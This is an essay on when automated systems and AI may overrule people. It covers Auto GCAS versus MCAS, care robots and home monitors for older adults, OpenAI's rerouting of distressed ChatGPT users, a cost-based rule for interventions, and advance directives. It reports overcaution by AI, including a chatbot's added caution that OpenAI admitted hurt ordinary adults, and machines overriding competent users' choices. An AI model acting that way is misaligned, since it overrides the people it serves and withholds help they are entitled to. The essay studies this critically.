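Military pilots also turned off ground-warning systems because the systems gave so many needless alarms, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014). The leading cause of death for F-16 pilots was flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, usually because they had become disoriented, concentrated too hard on a target or passed out in a tight turn. A warning could not help a pilot who had passed out. A study for the US Defense Department found that the rate of such crashes in its fighters had not changed despite the warning systems.

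The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over instead. It works in five steps:

1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts where the aircraft is heading.
3. It works out the height of the ground along the way.
4. It compares the two to see whether a crash is imminent.
5. If so, it rolls the wings level and climbs at five times the force of gravity, then gives control back to the pilot.

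Its designers ranked three requirements, which Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions", in that order. The system must never endanger the aircraft or pilot, and it must not get in the way of low flying, close formations or combat manoeuvres. It prevents crashes only within those limits, so if the designers had to choose between missing an occasional crash and interrupting pilots who were in control, they would accept the missed crash.

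Researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up at the limit of their own comfort, to find out what they would regard as interference. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Niedober and colleagues report that an automatic recovery didn't bother pilots if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground. At 900 kilometres an hour, an aircraft covers 375 metres in that time. The engineers called this margin the "nuisance budget", and all the errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted path had to fit within it.

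This method measures risk tolerance by watching people do the real task, then uses the result to decide when a machine may step in. The system acts only after an alert pilot would have pulled up, so it rarely overrules a deliberate choice. When it does act, the pilot has most likely lost consciousness or failed to see the ground. The timing was based on a group of test pilots, so an unusually bold pilot might still find it too early, but the Air Force got close enough without measuring each pilot.

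Pilots can also turn the system off, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes an override function. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms was the main reason they trusted the system. The pilots also liked that two arrows on their display move together as a recovery approaches, and that the manoeuvre is the one they learn in training. These pilots were experts who had flown with the system extensively, so less experienced users may not trust it as much.

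The system entered service on F-16s in 2014, thirty years after work on it began. In one of its first saves, a student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8g, and his aircraft fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him to recover. The system levelled the wings and pulled up. In *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, Wetsig counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020. Lockheed Martin later put the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These counts are strong evidence because investigators can check each case against the flight recording, and an unconscious pilot heading for the ground has few other ways to survive. In November 2025, AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* reported that the US Navy and Marine Corps would fit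 such systems to their F/A-18s. It also reported that the two services had admitted the technology could have prevented several fatal crashes.

Pilots may rely on the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes it will always save him may fly more aggressively, and could even use the two arrows to judge how low he can go. The engineers set the system to act at the last moment, assuming that pilots would keep flying as before.

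### MCAS

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also took control of an aircraft's nose, but pushed it down. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose at steep angles. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like the older models. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air.

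The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

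| | Auto GCAS | MCAS in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What set it off | A predicted collision with the ground | A high reading from one sensor |
| How long it acted | Until the path was clear | Up to about 10 seconds, and again if the reading stayed high |
| What pilots knew | Its display shows a recovery approaching | Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual |
| How pilots could stop it | An override function or an off switch | Two switches that also cut off the electric controls for the stabiliser |

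Pilots could overrule MCAS, but the override was weak because it worked only if they stayed calm, understood what was happening and were strong enough to move the stabiliser by hand. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the two switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but with the electric controls off they had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel, and apparently couldn't because the aircraft was flying so fast. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

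MCAS was one of several causes of the Lion Air crash. Investigators also found faults in maintenance and in how the crew handled the emergency. But the design of MCAS left very little room for such mistakes, and it violated the first requirement of Auto GCAS by putting a sound aircraft in danger. The pilots wanted the same thing as the passengers, so a difference in risk tolerance couldn't justify overriding them. The pilots also couldn't consent to MCAS, because Boeing hadn't told them about it.

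Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration allowed it to fly again in November 2020, with new training for pilots and three main changes to MCAS. The software now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can never push the nose down harder than pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

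## Care robots, home monitors and chatbots that overrule adults

Unlike pilots, who train for years with the systems that may overrule them, older people often live with machines that a relative, a landlord or a care home chose. Most of these machines are simple. A pad under a mattress sounds an alarm when someone gets up, a wristband reports its wearer's location, a sensor locks a door or alerts staff when it opens, and a home monitor texts a daughter if nobody has used the kettle by noon.

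### Alarms, trackers and locked doors

Care homes have combined robots and sensors for more than twenty years. *Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) describes a 106-bed retirement home in Osaka where robot teddy bears timed how quickly residents answered questions and reported unexpected changes to staff. Other sensors alerted staff when a resident got out of bed.

Bed alarms probably don't prevent falls. In 2012, Ronald Shorr and colleagues published a randomised trial covering 16 nursing units and 27,672 patients in an American hospital. Units encouraged to use bed alarms did so on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with about 2 on the other units, but their patients fell just as often. The alarms can also act as a restraint, keeping people in bed without physically holding them down. Since 2017, federal guidance for inspectors of American nursing homes has warned that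 residents may be afraid to move in case they set off the alarm.

People who live independently have also had trouble with monitoring. The gerontologist Clara Berridge studied six American apartment buildings for older people on low incomes, where tenants had been offered motion sensors for six years. These were ordinary flats, and the law presumes that their tenants can make their own decisions. Berridge interviewed residents, relatives and staff, and found that some tenants refused the system, some gave it up, and others used it in ways its makers had not intended. The system was designed around assumptions about how old people spend their day, so tenants with other habits got unwanted interruptions. Staff who followed up an alert chose not to tell the tenant what had prompted the visit, so the tenant had no chance to object to the alert. The staff feared complaints about privacy and knew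 that many tenants didn't realise how much the system recorded.

An automatic alert helped Toralv Østvang, a 67-year-old Norwegian who fainted in his bathroom one night in 2019. His Apple Watch detected a hard fall, got no response from him and called the emergency services. The police found him bleeding on the floor with fractures in his face. He was unconscious, so the watch didn't overrule any decision of his.

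A call button that the person has to press is a poor substitute for an automatic alert. In a study published in 2008, Jane Fleming and Carol Brayne followed 110 people aged over 90 for a year. Of the 66 who fell, 53 were unable to get up after at least one fall, and 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more. Call alarms were widely available, but in most of these long waits nobody used one. Long waits were also associated with serious injury and with later moves into long-term care. Some participants had severe cognitive impairment, so the figures don't describe only competent adults, but they suggest that an automatic alert can protect a person's independence as well as her physical safety.

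Researchers who test home monitors have paid little attention to whether the monitors respect people's choices. *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies* (Felber, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 156 articles published from 2000 to 2020. Autonomy came up in 10 of the 12 theoretical articles but in only 30 of the 144 empirical ones, and 55 of the empirical articles raised no ethical issue. The review found that many older people would give up some privacy if it let them stay at home, but wanted to be able to switch the technology off. Someone who accepts a monitor on those terms has not thereby agreed to whatever restrictions its data might later be used to justify.

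### Dementia is a separate case

Some of the most careful work on home monitoring concerns people with dementia, and its results don't transfer directly to competent adults. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a smart home that researchers built for one man with dementia after studying his habits and consulting his daughter and care workers. If he left the cooker or taps on, the system turned them off, but he could override it. If he went to the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed, and if he left anyway, it alerted staff in the building. His sleep and continence improved.

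This man kept more control than many competent adults would have behind a locked door. Location tracking can also increase a person's freedom if the alternative is keeping her indoors. *Assistive technologies for people with dementia* (Bennett, McDonald and colleagues, 2017) makes this point but warns that the same devices can restrict movement and intrude on privacy. It also argues that the United Nations disability convention requires governments to support people with dementia in making decisions, whereas older laws let someone else decide for them. A system that suits the man in the smart home may be wrong for the woman in the hall, who has no such impairment.

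### May a care robot restrain someone?

In their best-known warning, Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a robot that sees an older person about to climb on a chair to reach a cupboard and gently restrains her. They fear this could be a "slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics". A robot allowed to hold someone back from a chair might next take away fattening food, and a smart home that locks the door when its resident tries to leave could amount to imprisonment without trial.

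The slippery slope isn't inevitable, since a designer can let a robot turn off a forgotten cooker without letting it touch anyone. Sharkey and Sharkey's stronger objection is that a robot must recognise which activities are dangerous to restrain people only when it should, and they doubt that anyone should trust it to. They accept that stopping someone from walking into heavy traffic seems advisable, but leave open where to draw the line.

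The philosophers who advised ACCOMPANY, a European project that developed a home robot for older people, listed six values: autonomy, independence, enablement (helping people keep or regain abilities), safety, privacy and social connectedness. They proposed that autonomy should normally come first when these conflict. If a man would rather be bruised for a week than stay in his chair or use a walking frame, the robot should let him get up, and he should be able to turn off its reminders about the frame. If a pipe bursts, the robot may shut off the water, but it should then ask him, rather than an outsider, what to do next.

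This priority has limits. The robot should refuse to drop its owner from a balcony even if he orders it to, because it normally couldn't tell whether he was competent to give the order. It may also sometimes report a fall against his wishes. Under the framework, safety can override autonomy when the possible harm is major, and a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90. But the framework barely addresses probability. A broken hip would be a major harm to the woman in the hall, yet her chance of any fall on one climb is only about 180 in a million. If the possibility of a major harm were enough to overrule her, autonomy would hardly ever come first for someone her age.

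Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, takes a firmer position. Belén Liedo analyses ROB-IN, a Spanish project to build a robot that brings people things, helps them exercise and collects health information in their homes. Its intended users are older people who don't depend on others for care and can make their own decisions. Liedo concludes that such a robot should never act paternalistically towards them without human involvement, and gives four main reasons:

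- Its users are presumed capable of running their own lives. Someone who loses that capacity is no longer a suitable user.
- Whether paternalism is acceptable depends on the relationship. A parent may forbid a child to eat more sweets, but a stranger in the street has no such authority. Liedo takes this argument from the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho, and holds that a robot can't have the right kind of relationship with anyone.
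- The user still has relatives and doctors, who can deal with a conflict between her choices and her health. Nobody needs to delegate it to a machine.
- Managing one's own life is part of living well, so an override does some damage to the welfare it is supposed to protect.

In Liedo's example, a care robot's user ignores advice to avoid salt. A relative might be justified in removing salt from her meals, but the robot would not be.

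The argument about relationships doesn't apply to every intervention, since even a stranger may pull Mill's traveller off a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. It works best against a robot that overrules someone who has understood the risk. Liedo also makes a large exception for robots that take part in paternalism by people, though that paternalism would then have to meet the standards for human conduct. If the woman's son switches on the cupboard lock, her objection is to him. Liedo's rule therefore mainly restricts manufacturers, who might otherwise ship a robot that locks cupboards on its own.

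### The carers' side

When an older person takes a risk, relatives often have to deal with the consequences. *Care, monitoring, and companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) reports on 21 focus groups that the ACCOMPANY project held in Britain, France and the Netherlands. The 123 participants were older people, paid carers, and relatives or friends who provided unpaid care. They discussed a fictional case about Louis, a 75-year-old man who often falls but can usually get up. After one fall he lay on the floor for hours and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him for days. They want his robot to alert them whenever he falls, but he refuses.

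Some participants in all three kinds of group thought the family's interests should count. One British participant saw "a bit of a quid pro quo", given how much the daughters-in-law did for Louis. Jenkins and Draper agree that an older person's interests should sometimes give way. They also conclude that briefly limiting someone's autonomy can be justified if it protects his autonomy in the longer term, as it might for a man who could otherwise lie undiscovered for a day and never live alone again.

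That last argument needs a limit, because almost any restriction could be presented as protecting future independence. Most participants wanted the robot to call for help even if Louis objected, but only after giving him time to get up. Several suggested letting him choose whom it called. The argument works well for this kind of alert, which leaves him free to walk wherever he likes. It works less well for the family's decision to take away his walking sticks so that he would have to use a frame. Participants largely thought that relatives should not have done this without medical advice.

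A Dutch carer said that Louis's children couldn't force him to accept help, but could tell him they would stop looking after him if he refused. This may be harsh, but his relatives have a right to decide how much of their time to give him, which doesn't include a right to decide how he spends his own. Their motives may also be mixed, since some participants suspected that the family wanted to stop Louis gambling online to protect their inheritance.

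Monitoring may not make carers' lives easier. Felber and colleagues found that carers worried about the time they would need to learn a system and respond to its alerts. In *Co-creating Humanistic AI AgeTech to Support Dynamic Care Ecosystems*, Hwang, Tannou and colleagues (2024) point out that if relatives install protective technology against someone's wishes, she may start to hide her difficulties, which creates new dangers. For example, she might stop mentioning that she feels dizzy. The paper's working group of 13, which included older people, carers, clinicians and entrepreneurs, held that older adults have the right to take risks that affect themselves.

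### What users say they want

Most user studies have asked people to imagine a robot. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to 21 people and asked how much in control each would make them feel, on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the scores implied by the study's statistical model.

| Robot | Who determines what it does | Sense of control |
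|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled by the user | The user, at every moment | 3.4 |
| Acts by itself after the user teaches it | The user, in advance | 2.5 |
| Acts by itself as its maker programmed it | The manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Remote-controlled by a professional | A stranger | 1.4 |

An autonomous robot that followed the user's own instructions scored well above one that followed the manufacturer's. A robot controlled by a stranger scored about as low as the manufacturer's robot, even though it didn't act autonomously. If users trusted the professional, the score rose to about 2.6. People seem to mind automation less than somebody else being in charge. A robot that locked the ladder cupboard only under rules its owner had written might therefore bother her much less than one that followed its maker's rules.

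Participants also wanted more control when a task was riskier. They were happy to let a robot water plants by itself, but most wanted to control it themselves when it fetched medicine or made a snack for a child with allergies. The danger in these tasks came from the robot making a mistake, so this doesn't show that participants wanted freedom to endanger themselves. All 21 participants were aged 18 to 34, all but three were women, and none used the robots in the study, so their answers are a poor guide to what an 85-year-old would say after a year with a real robot.

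Disabled people have particular reason to worry about unwanted help. *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) defines "robot-mediated paternalism" as the involvement of a robot in an action meant to benefit a user who doesn't know its aim or doesn't want it. The definition covers hidden nudges as well as force, and it keeps attention on the robot's designers. In the paper's example, María has had a stroke that affected her memory and balance, and her son gives her a robot that sends him alerts she thinks are unnecessary. Each report it sends about her without her consent is paternalistic, and if he forced her to have the robot, its presence would be paternalistic too. The paper doesn't settle what the son should do if he and María can't agree. It is a conceptual paper, but other researchers have asked disabled people directly. Yang and colleagues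 cite studies of robots that feed people or guide blind travellers, in which users wanted to take control at particular points rather than have the robot do everything.

Older polls are now mainly of historical interest. In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey, 60% of Europeans wanted to ban robots from caring for children, older people and disabled people. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports 325 responses to an online poll about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor has told her to stop drinking, and Jack, a severely obese man who wants junk food. More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey the patient at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half did if somebody else owned it. When asked directly whether ownership should matter, they split evenly. The respondents were probably not typical of the public, but ownership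 is still a practical problem because the person who buys a care robot is often not the person who lives with it.

### Chatbots and people in distress

A chatbot can refuse to answer, hand the conversation to a more cautious model or, if its maker allows it, alert someone. Refusing usually doesn't override the user's choice, since they can look elsewhere, but it can still matter a good deal to someone who relies on the chatbot.

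In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, including four over suicides, three of them by adults.

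OpenAI acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In September it said that when its software detected signs of acute distress, it would switch the conversation to a slower "reasoning" model, whichever model the user had chosen. It also said it would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT. When in doubt, it would treat a user as under 18, and adults could then prove their age.

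Adults soon complained that the routing sent some of their emotional messages to a different model. Many of them paid for ChatGPT partly to keep using GPT-4o, an older model that they found warmer. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, explained that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the model if asked. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's caution had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. The age estimates began to affect ordinary accounts in January 2026, and adults mistaken for teenagers could correct the error with a selfie or an identity document. The following month, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, removing the option that many of the complaints had been about.

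OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. These scores measure what the model writes, not whether routing prevented any deaths or how often it redirected people who were in no danger.

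Someone in a suicidal crisis may not be able to weigh a decision, so a soft paternalist would generally accept a brief intervention. Sending a message to a model that answers better is among the mildest. The adults' best objection is that OpenAI, like the staff in Berridge's apartment buildings, did it without telling them at the time. The age check exists to protect children, so it isn't paternalistic towards an adult it mistakes for a child, but that adult has to give up some privacy to be treated as an adult.

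### Written rules on risks to oneself

Most of the dangerous activities people discuss with chatbots, such as solo hiking, long fasts, riding motorcycles and climbing ladders, have nothing to do with suicide. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how its Claude models should behave in such cases. If a legal activity is dangerous only to the person asking, Claude should weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy and generally "err on the side of their autonomy". Claude may express concern, but the decision belongs to the user.

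OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, reaches a similar result through more general rules. In the 2025 versions, the model should briefly point out when a request seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals, then respect the user's decision. The model must not encourage or enable self-harm. If someone may be in imminent danger, it should express concern and offer safety advice without lecturing.

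Under both the constitution and the Model Spec, a chatbot should tell an 85-year-old woman how to change a light bulb from a stepladder. It could suggest that someone hold the ladder, but it shouldn't make its help conditional on that. The constitution protects her choice more clearly, because it says to lean towards autonomy when autonomy and welfare conflict. The Model Spec relies more on the model's judgment of her long-term goals, and a model could easily assume that an old woman's main goal is to avoid falling.

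Neither document guarantees how a model will behave, and a company that builds a product on a model can add restrictions. The constitution lets such a company narrow what Claude will discuss. Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. A robot maker could stop its robot from discussing ladders at all, but the robot should still tell the woman that it can't help with them.

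### When software calls for help

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not reporting users at risk of self-harm to the police, out of respect for their privacy, although it might report threats to other people. For teenagers at risk, it planned to try to contact the parents, and then the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and the danger was imminent.

The death of Sophie Rottenberg illustrates the arguments for and against having chatbots report users who are at risk of suicide. She was 29 when she killed herself in early 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later found that she had confided in ChatGPT for months. The chatbot had urged her to get professional help but could not alert anyone else. Reiley argued in the *New York Times* that a human therapist might have intervened. She also recognised that her daughter may have told the chatbot things she hid from her therapist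 because it couldn't report her. If chatbots called the police, they might save some people but discourage others from disclosing suicidal thoughts.

Facebook has used software to find posts by people who may be suicidal, with staff reviewing the posts before anyone contacts the emergency services. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that this work had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. That figure doesn't show how many of them were in danger or how they felt about the visit.

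Better numbers exist for phones that report crashes. In 2022, Apple introduced a feature that calls the emergency services if a phone or watch detects what seems to be a severe car crash and the owner doesn't respond. Skiers soon began to trigger it by accident. Over one weekend in January 2023, the emergency call centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automatic crash reports from ski areas, none of which involved an emergency. A fire department in Nagano prefecture, Japan, received 919 emergency calls between mid-December and late January, and 134 of them (about 15%) were false crash reports, mostly from skiers.

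These skiers were adults who had chosen a somewhat risky sport, and their phones classified ordinary falls as emergencies. A skier with a phone in a jacket pocket has little chance to notice the countdown and cancel the call. The false alarms mainly burdened other people, because dispatchers had to call back or send someone to look, which took time away from callers who needed help.

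## How strongly to intervene: thresholds, false alarms and advance consent

Even a robot that knows something about its owner's risk tolerance needs a rule for deciding when to act on it. One proposal is to compare the harm that each intervention would avert with what it would cost the person, using her own values for both:

1. For each action on the ladder of interventions, from a warning to a locked cupboard, estimate *m*, the number of micromorts it would avert. Count injuries as fractions of a death.
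2. Multiply *m* by *k*, the value she puts on avoiding one micromort.
3. Subtract *c*, the cost of the action to her. This includes her time, the value of any activity she gives up and whatever she loses by not making the choice herself.
4. Take the action with the highest value of *k* × *m* − *c*, or do nothing if no action has a positive value.

The first step is easy to get wrong, because a device can detect danger without reducing it. According to *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 review, most hospital trials of pressure sensors found no significant difference in falls. Only one of the nine studies that counted falls found a clear benefit, an average of 1.6 fewer a month. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (2026) compared hospital patients watched by AI cameras with similar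 patients who were not. The watched patients had 17 falls, six of which caused more serious injuries, and the unwatched patients had 20, four of which caused such injuries. These numbers are too small to show whether the cameras prevent injuries, so a designer who assumed a large *m* for them would be guessing.

### Three levels of risk

The earlier figure of $71 for a locked cupboard used the average value of a micromort. Suppose instead that the robot admits it doesn't know the woman's *k*, and thinks it equally likely to be $4, $14.20 or $40. Changing the bulb today is worth $60 to her, and she is unaware of any danger. She might be in one of three situations:

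- She is making an ordinary climb, which carries 1 micromort.
- On Monday she started taking tablets that can cause dizziness, and she hasn't read the leaflet. The climb carries 10 micromorts.
- She is reaching for a light fitting with a bare live wire, and has a 1-in-100 chance of dying (10,000 micromorts) in the next few seconds.

A spoken warning costs her $1 in time and patience and has an 80% chance of making her understand the danger. Keeping the cupboard shut until she answers a question costs $3 and raises that chance to 98%. If she understands the danger, she decides by her own *k*. Blocking her costs $70, which is the $60 bulb plus $10 for the loss of control. In the third situation, the robot blocks her by cutting the power to the hall. The table gives her average gain compared with doing nothing.

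| Action | Ordinary climb | New tablets | Live wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | −$1 | **+$112** | +$155,000 |
| Pause and ask | −$3 | **+$135** | No time |
| Block | −$51 | +$124 | **+$194,000** |

The robot should leave her alone in the first case, ask her in the second and cut the power in the third. These figures are invented, and different ones would change the thresholds for each response.

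The second case shows why uncertainty about *k* favours asking. If the robot knew that she valued a micromort at $40, asking and blocking would each gain her about $330. But if her *k* is $4, the risk costs her only $40, so she would still want to climb after hearing about the tablets. Blocking her would then leave her $30 worse off. Asking lets her decide by her own *k*, even though the robot never learns it.

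With these numbers, blocking becomes better than asking at about 21 micromorts, because 2% of people miss the question and the harm to them begins to outweigh the inconvenience to everyone else of being blocked. The robot can deal with missed questions by waiting for an answer that shows she has understood. If she understands the risk and still wants to climb, the robot has probably misjudged what the bulb is worth to her, how much risk she accepts or how dangerous the climb is for someone with her skill. It should then change its estimate and unlock the cupboard.

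### When the danger is rare

So far we have assumed that the robot identifies its situation correctly. Real detectors make mistakes, and when danger is rare, about half of even an accurate detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a mobility scooter won't start if its sensors indicate that the rider is too ill to steer. It detects 99% of dangerous trips and wrongly blocks 0.1% of safe ones. The table shows the results over a million trips.

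| Dangerous trips | Rightly stopped | Wrongly stopped | Share of lockouts that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 9% |
| **1 in 1,000** | **990** | **999** | **50%** |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 91% |

If 1 trip in 1,000 is dangerous, about half of all lockouts affect people who were in no danger. Detecting every dangerous trip would barely change that share, because the false alarms come from the 999,000 safe trips in every million. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the share to 9%.

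Drunk driving is rarer still. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in a year, or about one trip in 1,800. If a detector were right 99.9% of the time about both drunk and sober drivers, about 64% of the drivers it stopped would be sober.

False alarms weaken the case for blocking more than the case for asking, because a needless question takes only a minute of the woman's time, while a needless lock leaves her without light until Sunday. Suppose half of the robot's alarms about the tablets are false, meaning that she is making an ordinary climb. The average gain from blocking her falls from $124 to $37, while the gain from asking falls from $135 to $66. If nine in ten alarms are false, blocking her loses $33 on average, but asking still gains $11.

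### Alarm fatigue

Even warnings that interrupt people only slightly can do harm if people start ignoring them. Most of the evidence on this "alarm fatigue" comes from hospitals. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and earlier studies in which more than 80% of alarms needed no action. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a 2026 review, cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led staff to silence or ignore alarms.

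Measurements of what staff do are less worrying. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical, caused by faults such as a loose electrode. One nurse compared the constant beeping to "the boy who cried wolf". Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms within 11 seconds and less severe ones within 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to a severe alarm by one second, while fewer than five extra alarms an hour slowed the response to a less severe one by the same amount.

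Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes another hospital study, which found that needless alarms in the previous two hours did not affect how fast nurses responded. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Experienced staff seem able to pick out the important alarms, so fatigue mostly affects how they respond to minor ones.

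That gives the maker of a home robot little reassurance, because most of the robot's warnings are minor and its owner has no training in telling which are serious. If needless warnings halved the chance that the woman listened, from 80% to 40%, a warning about her tablets would be worth $55 to her instead of $112. Each needless warning therefore does harm beyond the interruption itself. Johansson and colleagues' interviewees wanted to adjust alarm thresholds to each patient but said that staff rarely did. A robot could do this automatically, for example by no longer mentioning the top step to someone who has never stood on it.

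An alarm also achieves little if nobody responds to it. *AI in Long-Term Care* (2026) argues that an accurate fall detector is a reliable safeguard only when staff check its alerts and act on them in time.

### What a short delay can find out

Feinberg allowed a short delay to test whether a choice is informed. For the delay to serve that purpose, the robot's question should include the fact the person may be unaware of: "Your new tablets can make you dizzy. Do you still want to go up?" If the woman replies that she took one this morning and feels steady, she has shown that she understands the danger and has weighed it. If she asks, "What tablets?", the robot should explain before it asks again.

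Once a person has given an informed answer, the robot should ask again only when something relevant has changed, such as a new prescription or a recent fall. Repeating the question until she gives up is another way of blocking her, and asking it every month will teach her to say yes without listening.

A delay is usually a mild intervention because it is easy to reverse. If a robot holds someone back because it wrongly predicts she will fall, she loses a minute, whereas a fall might leave her unable to live alone. But even a short delay can be dangerous in an emergency. A lock on the front door might slow someone escaping from a fire, and a lock on the medicine cabinet might keep an inhaler from someone who can't breathe. Designers therefore have to consider the worst harm a delay could cause as well as its usual effect.

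In the live wire case, the robot may cut the power before asking, because she could die before she answered and can easily turn the power back on. It should tell her immediately what it did and why. Grabbing her would be harder to justify, since it could cause a fall, which can't be undone. When the only possible action is itself dangerous, the robot has to weigh that danger against the threat, however urgent the threat is.

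### Consent given in advance

A person can also decide before an emergency how the system should intervene. When the robot arrives, the woman might tell it to cut the power if she is about to touch a live wire, and to call her son only if she has been on the floor for ten minutes. Choosing these settings herself removes much of the objection to paternalism, provided she understands them and her son isn't pressuring her.

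Medicine already has documents of this kind, called advance directives. According to *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry*, English law gives an advance directive the same status as a competent adult's present decision if it is clearly established and applies to the circumstances. Whether an instruction applies to the circumstances would matter for a robot too. If the woman said "don't call anyone when I fall" because she was thinking of bruises, her instruction may not cover a fall that knocks her unconscious. The robot should ask about that case when she chooses the setting.

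Some people want to give an instruction that they can't later cancel. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without following it to his death, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. Psychiatrists call similar agreements Ulysses contracts or self-binding directives. A patient with bipolar disorder, for example, may ask doctors to treat her during a future manic episode even if she refuses. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that, unlike an ordinary advance directive, a self-binding directive can't be revoked in the circumstances for which it was written.

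In a survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77% favoured self-binding directives, according to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021). Of the 565 whose written reasons could be analysed, 82% were in favour, and most of these said that illness distorts their thinking. But 26 of the 65 opponents who gave reasons thought that their decisions when unwell were still valid. Fewer than 6% of the people invited completed the survey, so respondents may be unusually interested in such directives. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that the Netherlands has allowed them since 2008, but very few patients there have completed one.

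Suppose the woman told her robot at 80, "Never let me up a ladder after I turn 85, whatever I say." She is now 85, clear-headed, and wants to climb a ladder to change a bulb. Should the robot follow her earlier instruction or let her climb?

At 80, the woman had time to think, and her instruction would be pointless if she could cancel it the moment it became inconvenient. But at 85 she knows things she could only guess at earlier, such as how steady she is and how long her son takes to visit. She also bears the consequences, whether she falls or sits in the dark.

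In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) argue that a patient's later wishes should prevail over her earlier request if she is still competent. They discuss patients who ask Swedish hospitals to detain them because they fear their own suicidal impulses. Such a patient may be competent both when she asks and when she later wants to leave, so detaining her would override a competent adult. Lundahl and colleagues accept compulsory care that benefits people who can't make the decision themselves. But they hold that doubt about a patient's competence, or about the benefit, is not enough to justify detaining her, even if she agreed to it beforehand.

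By that standard, the robot should unlock the cupboard, but the answer changes if she can no longer make the decision. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes directives that help doctors recognise when a patient has lost the capacity to decide about treatment, and that doctors may enforce only then. The woman could similarly tell her robot, "If I get the ladder out at three in the morning and can't say why, I'm not myself." Ulysses's order had the same strength because he predicted exactly what would distort his judgment, whereas turning 85 isn't a distortion of that kind.

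Temptation is a harder case, because someone who craves a cigarette or a bet may be competent and still not trust herself. One compromise is to let her cancel the restriction after a delay she chose in advance, such as 24 hours. The delay gives her some protection against a passing impulse, while still letting her undo her earlier decision if her circumstances change.

### One default or many

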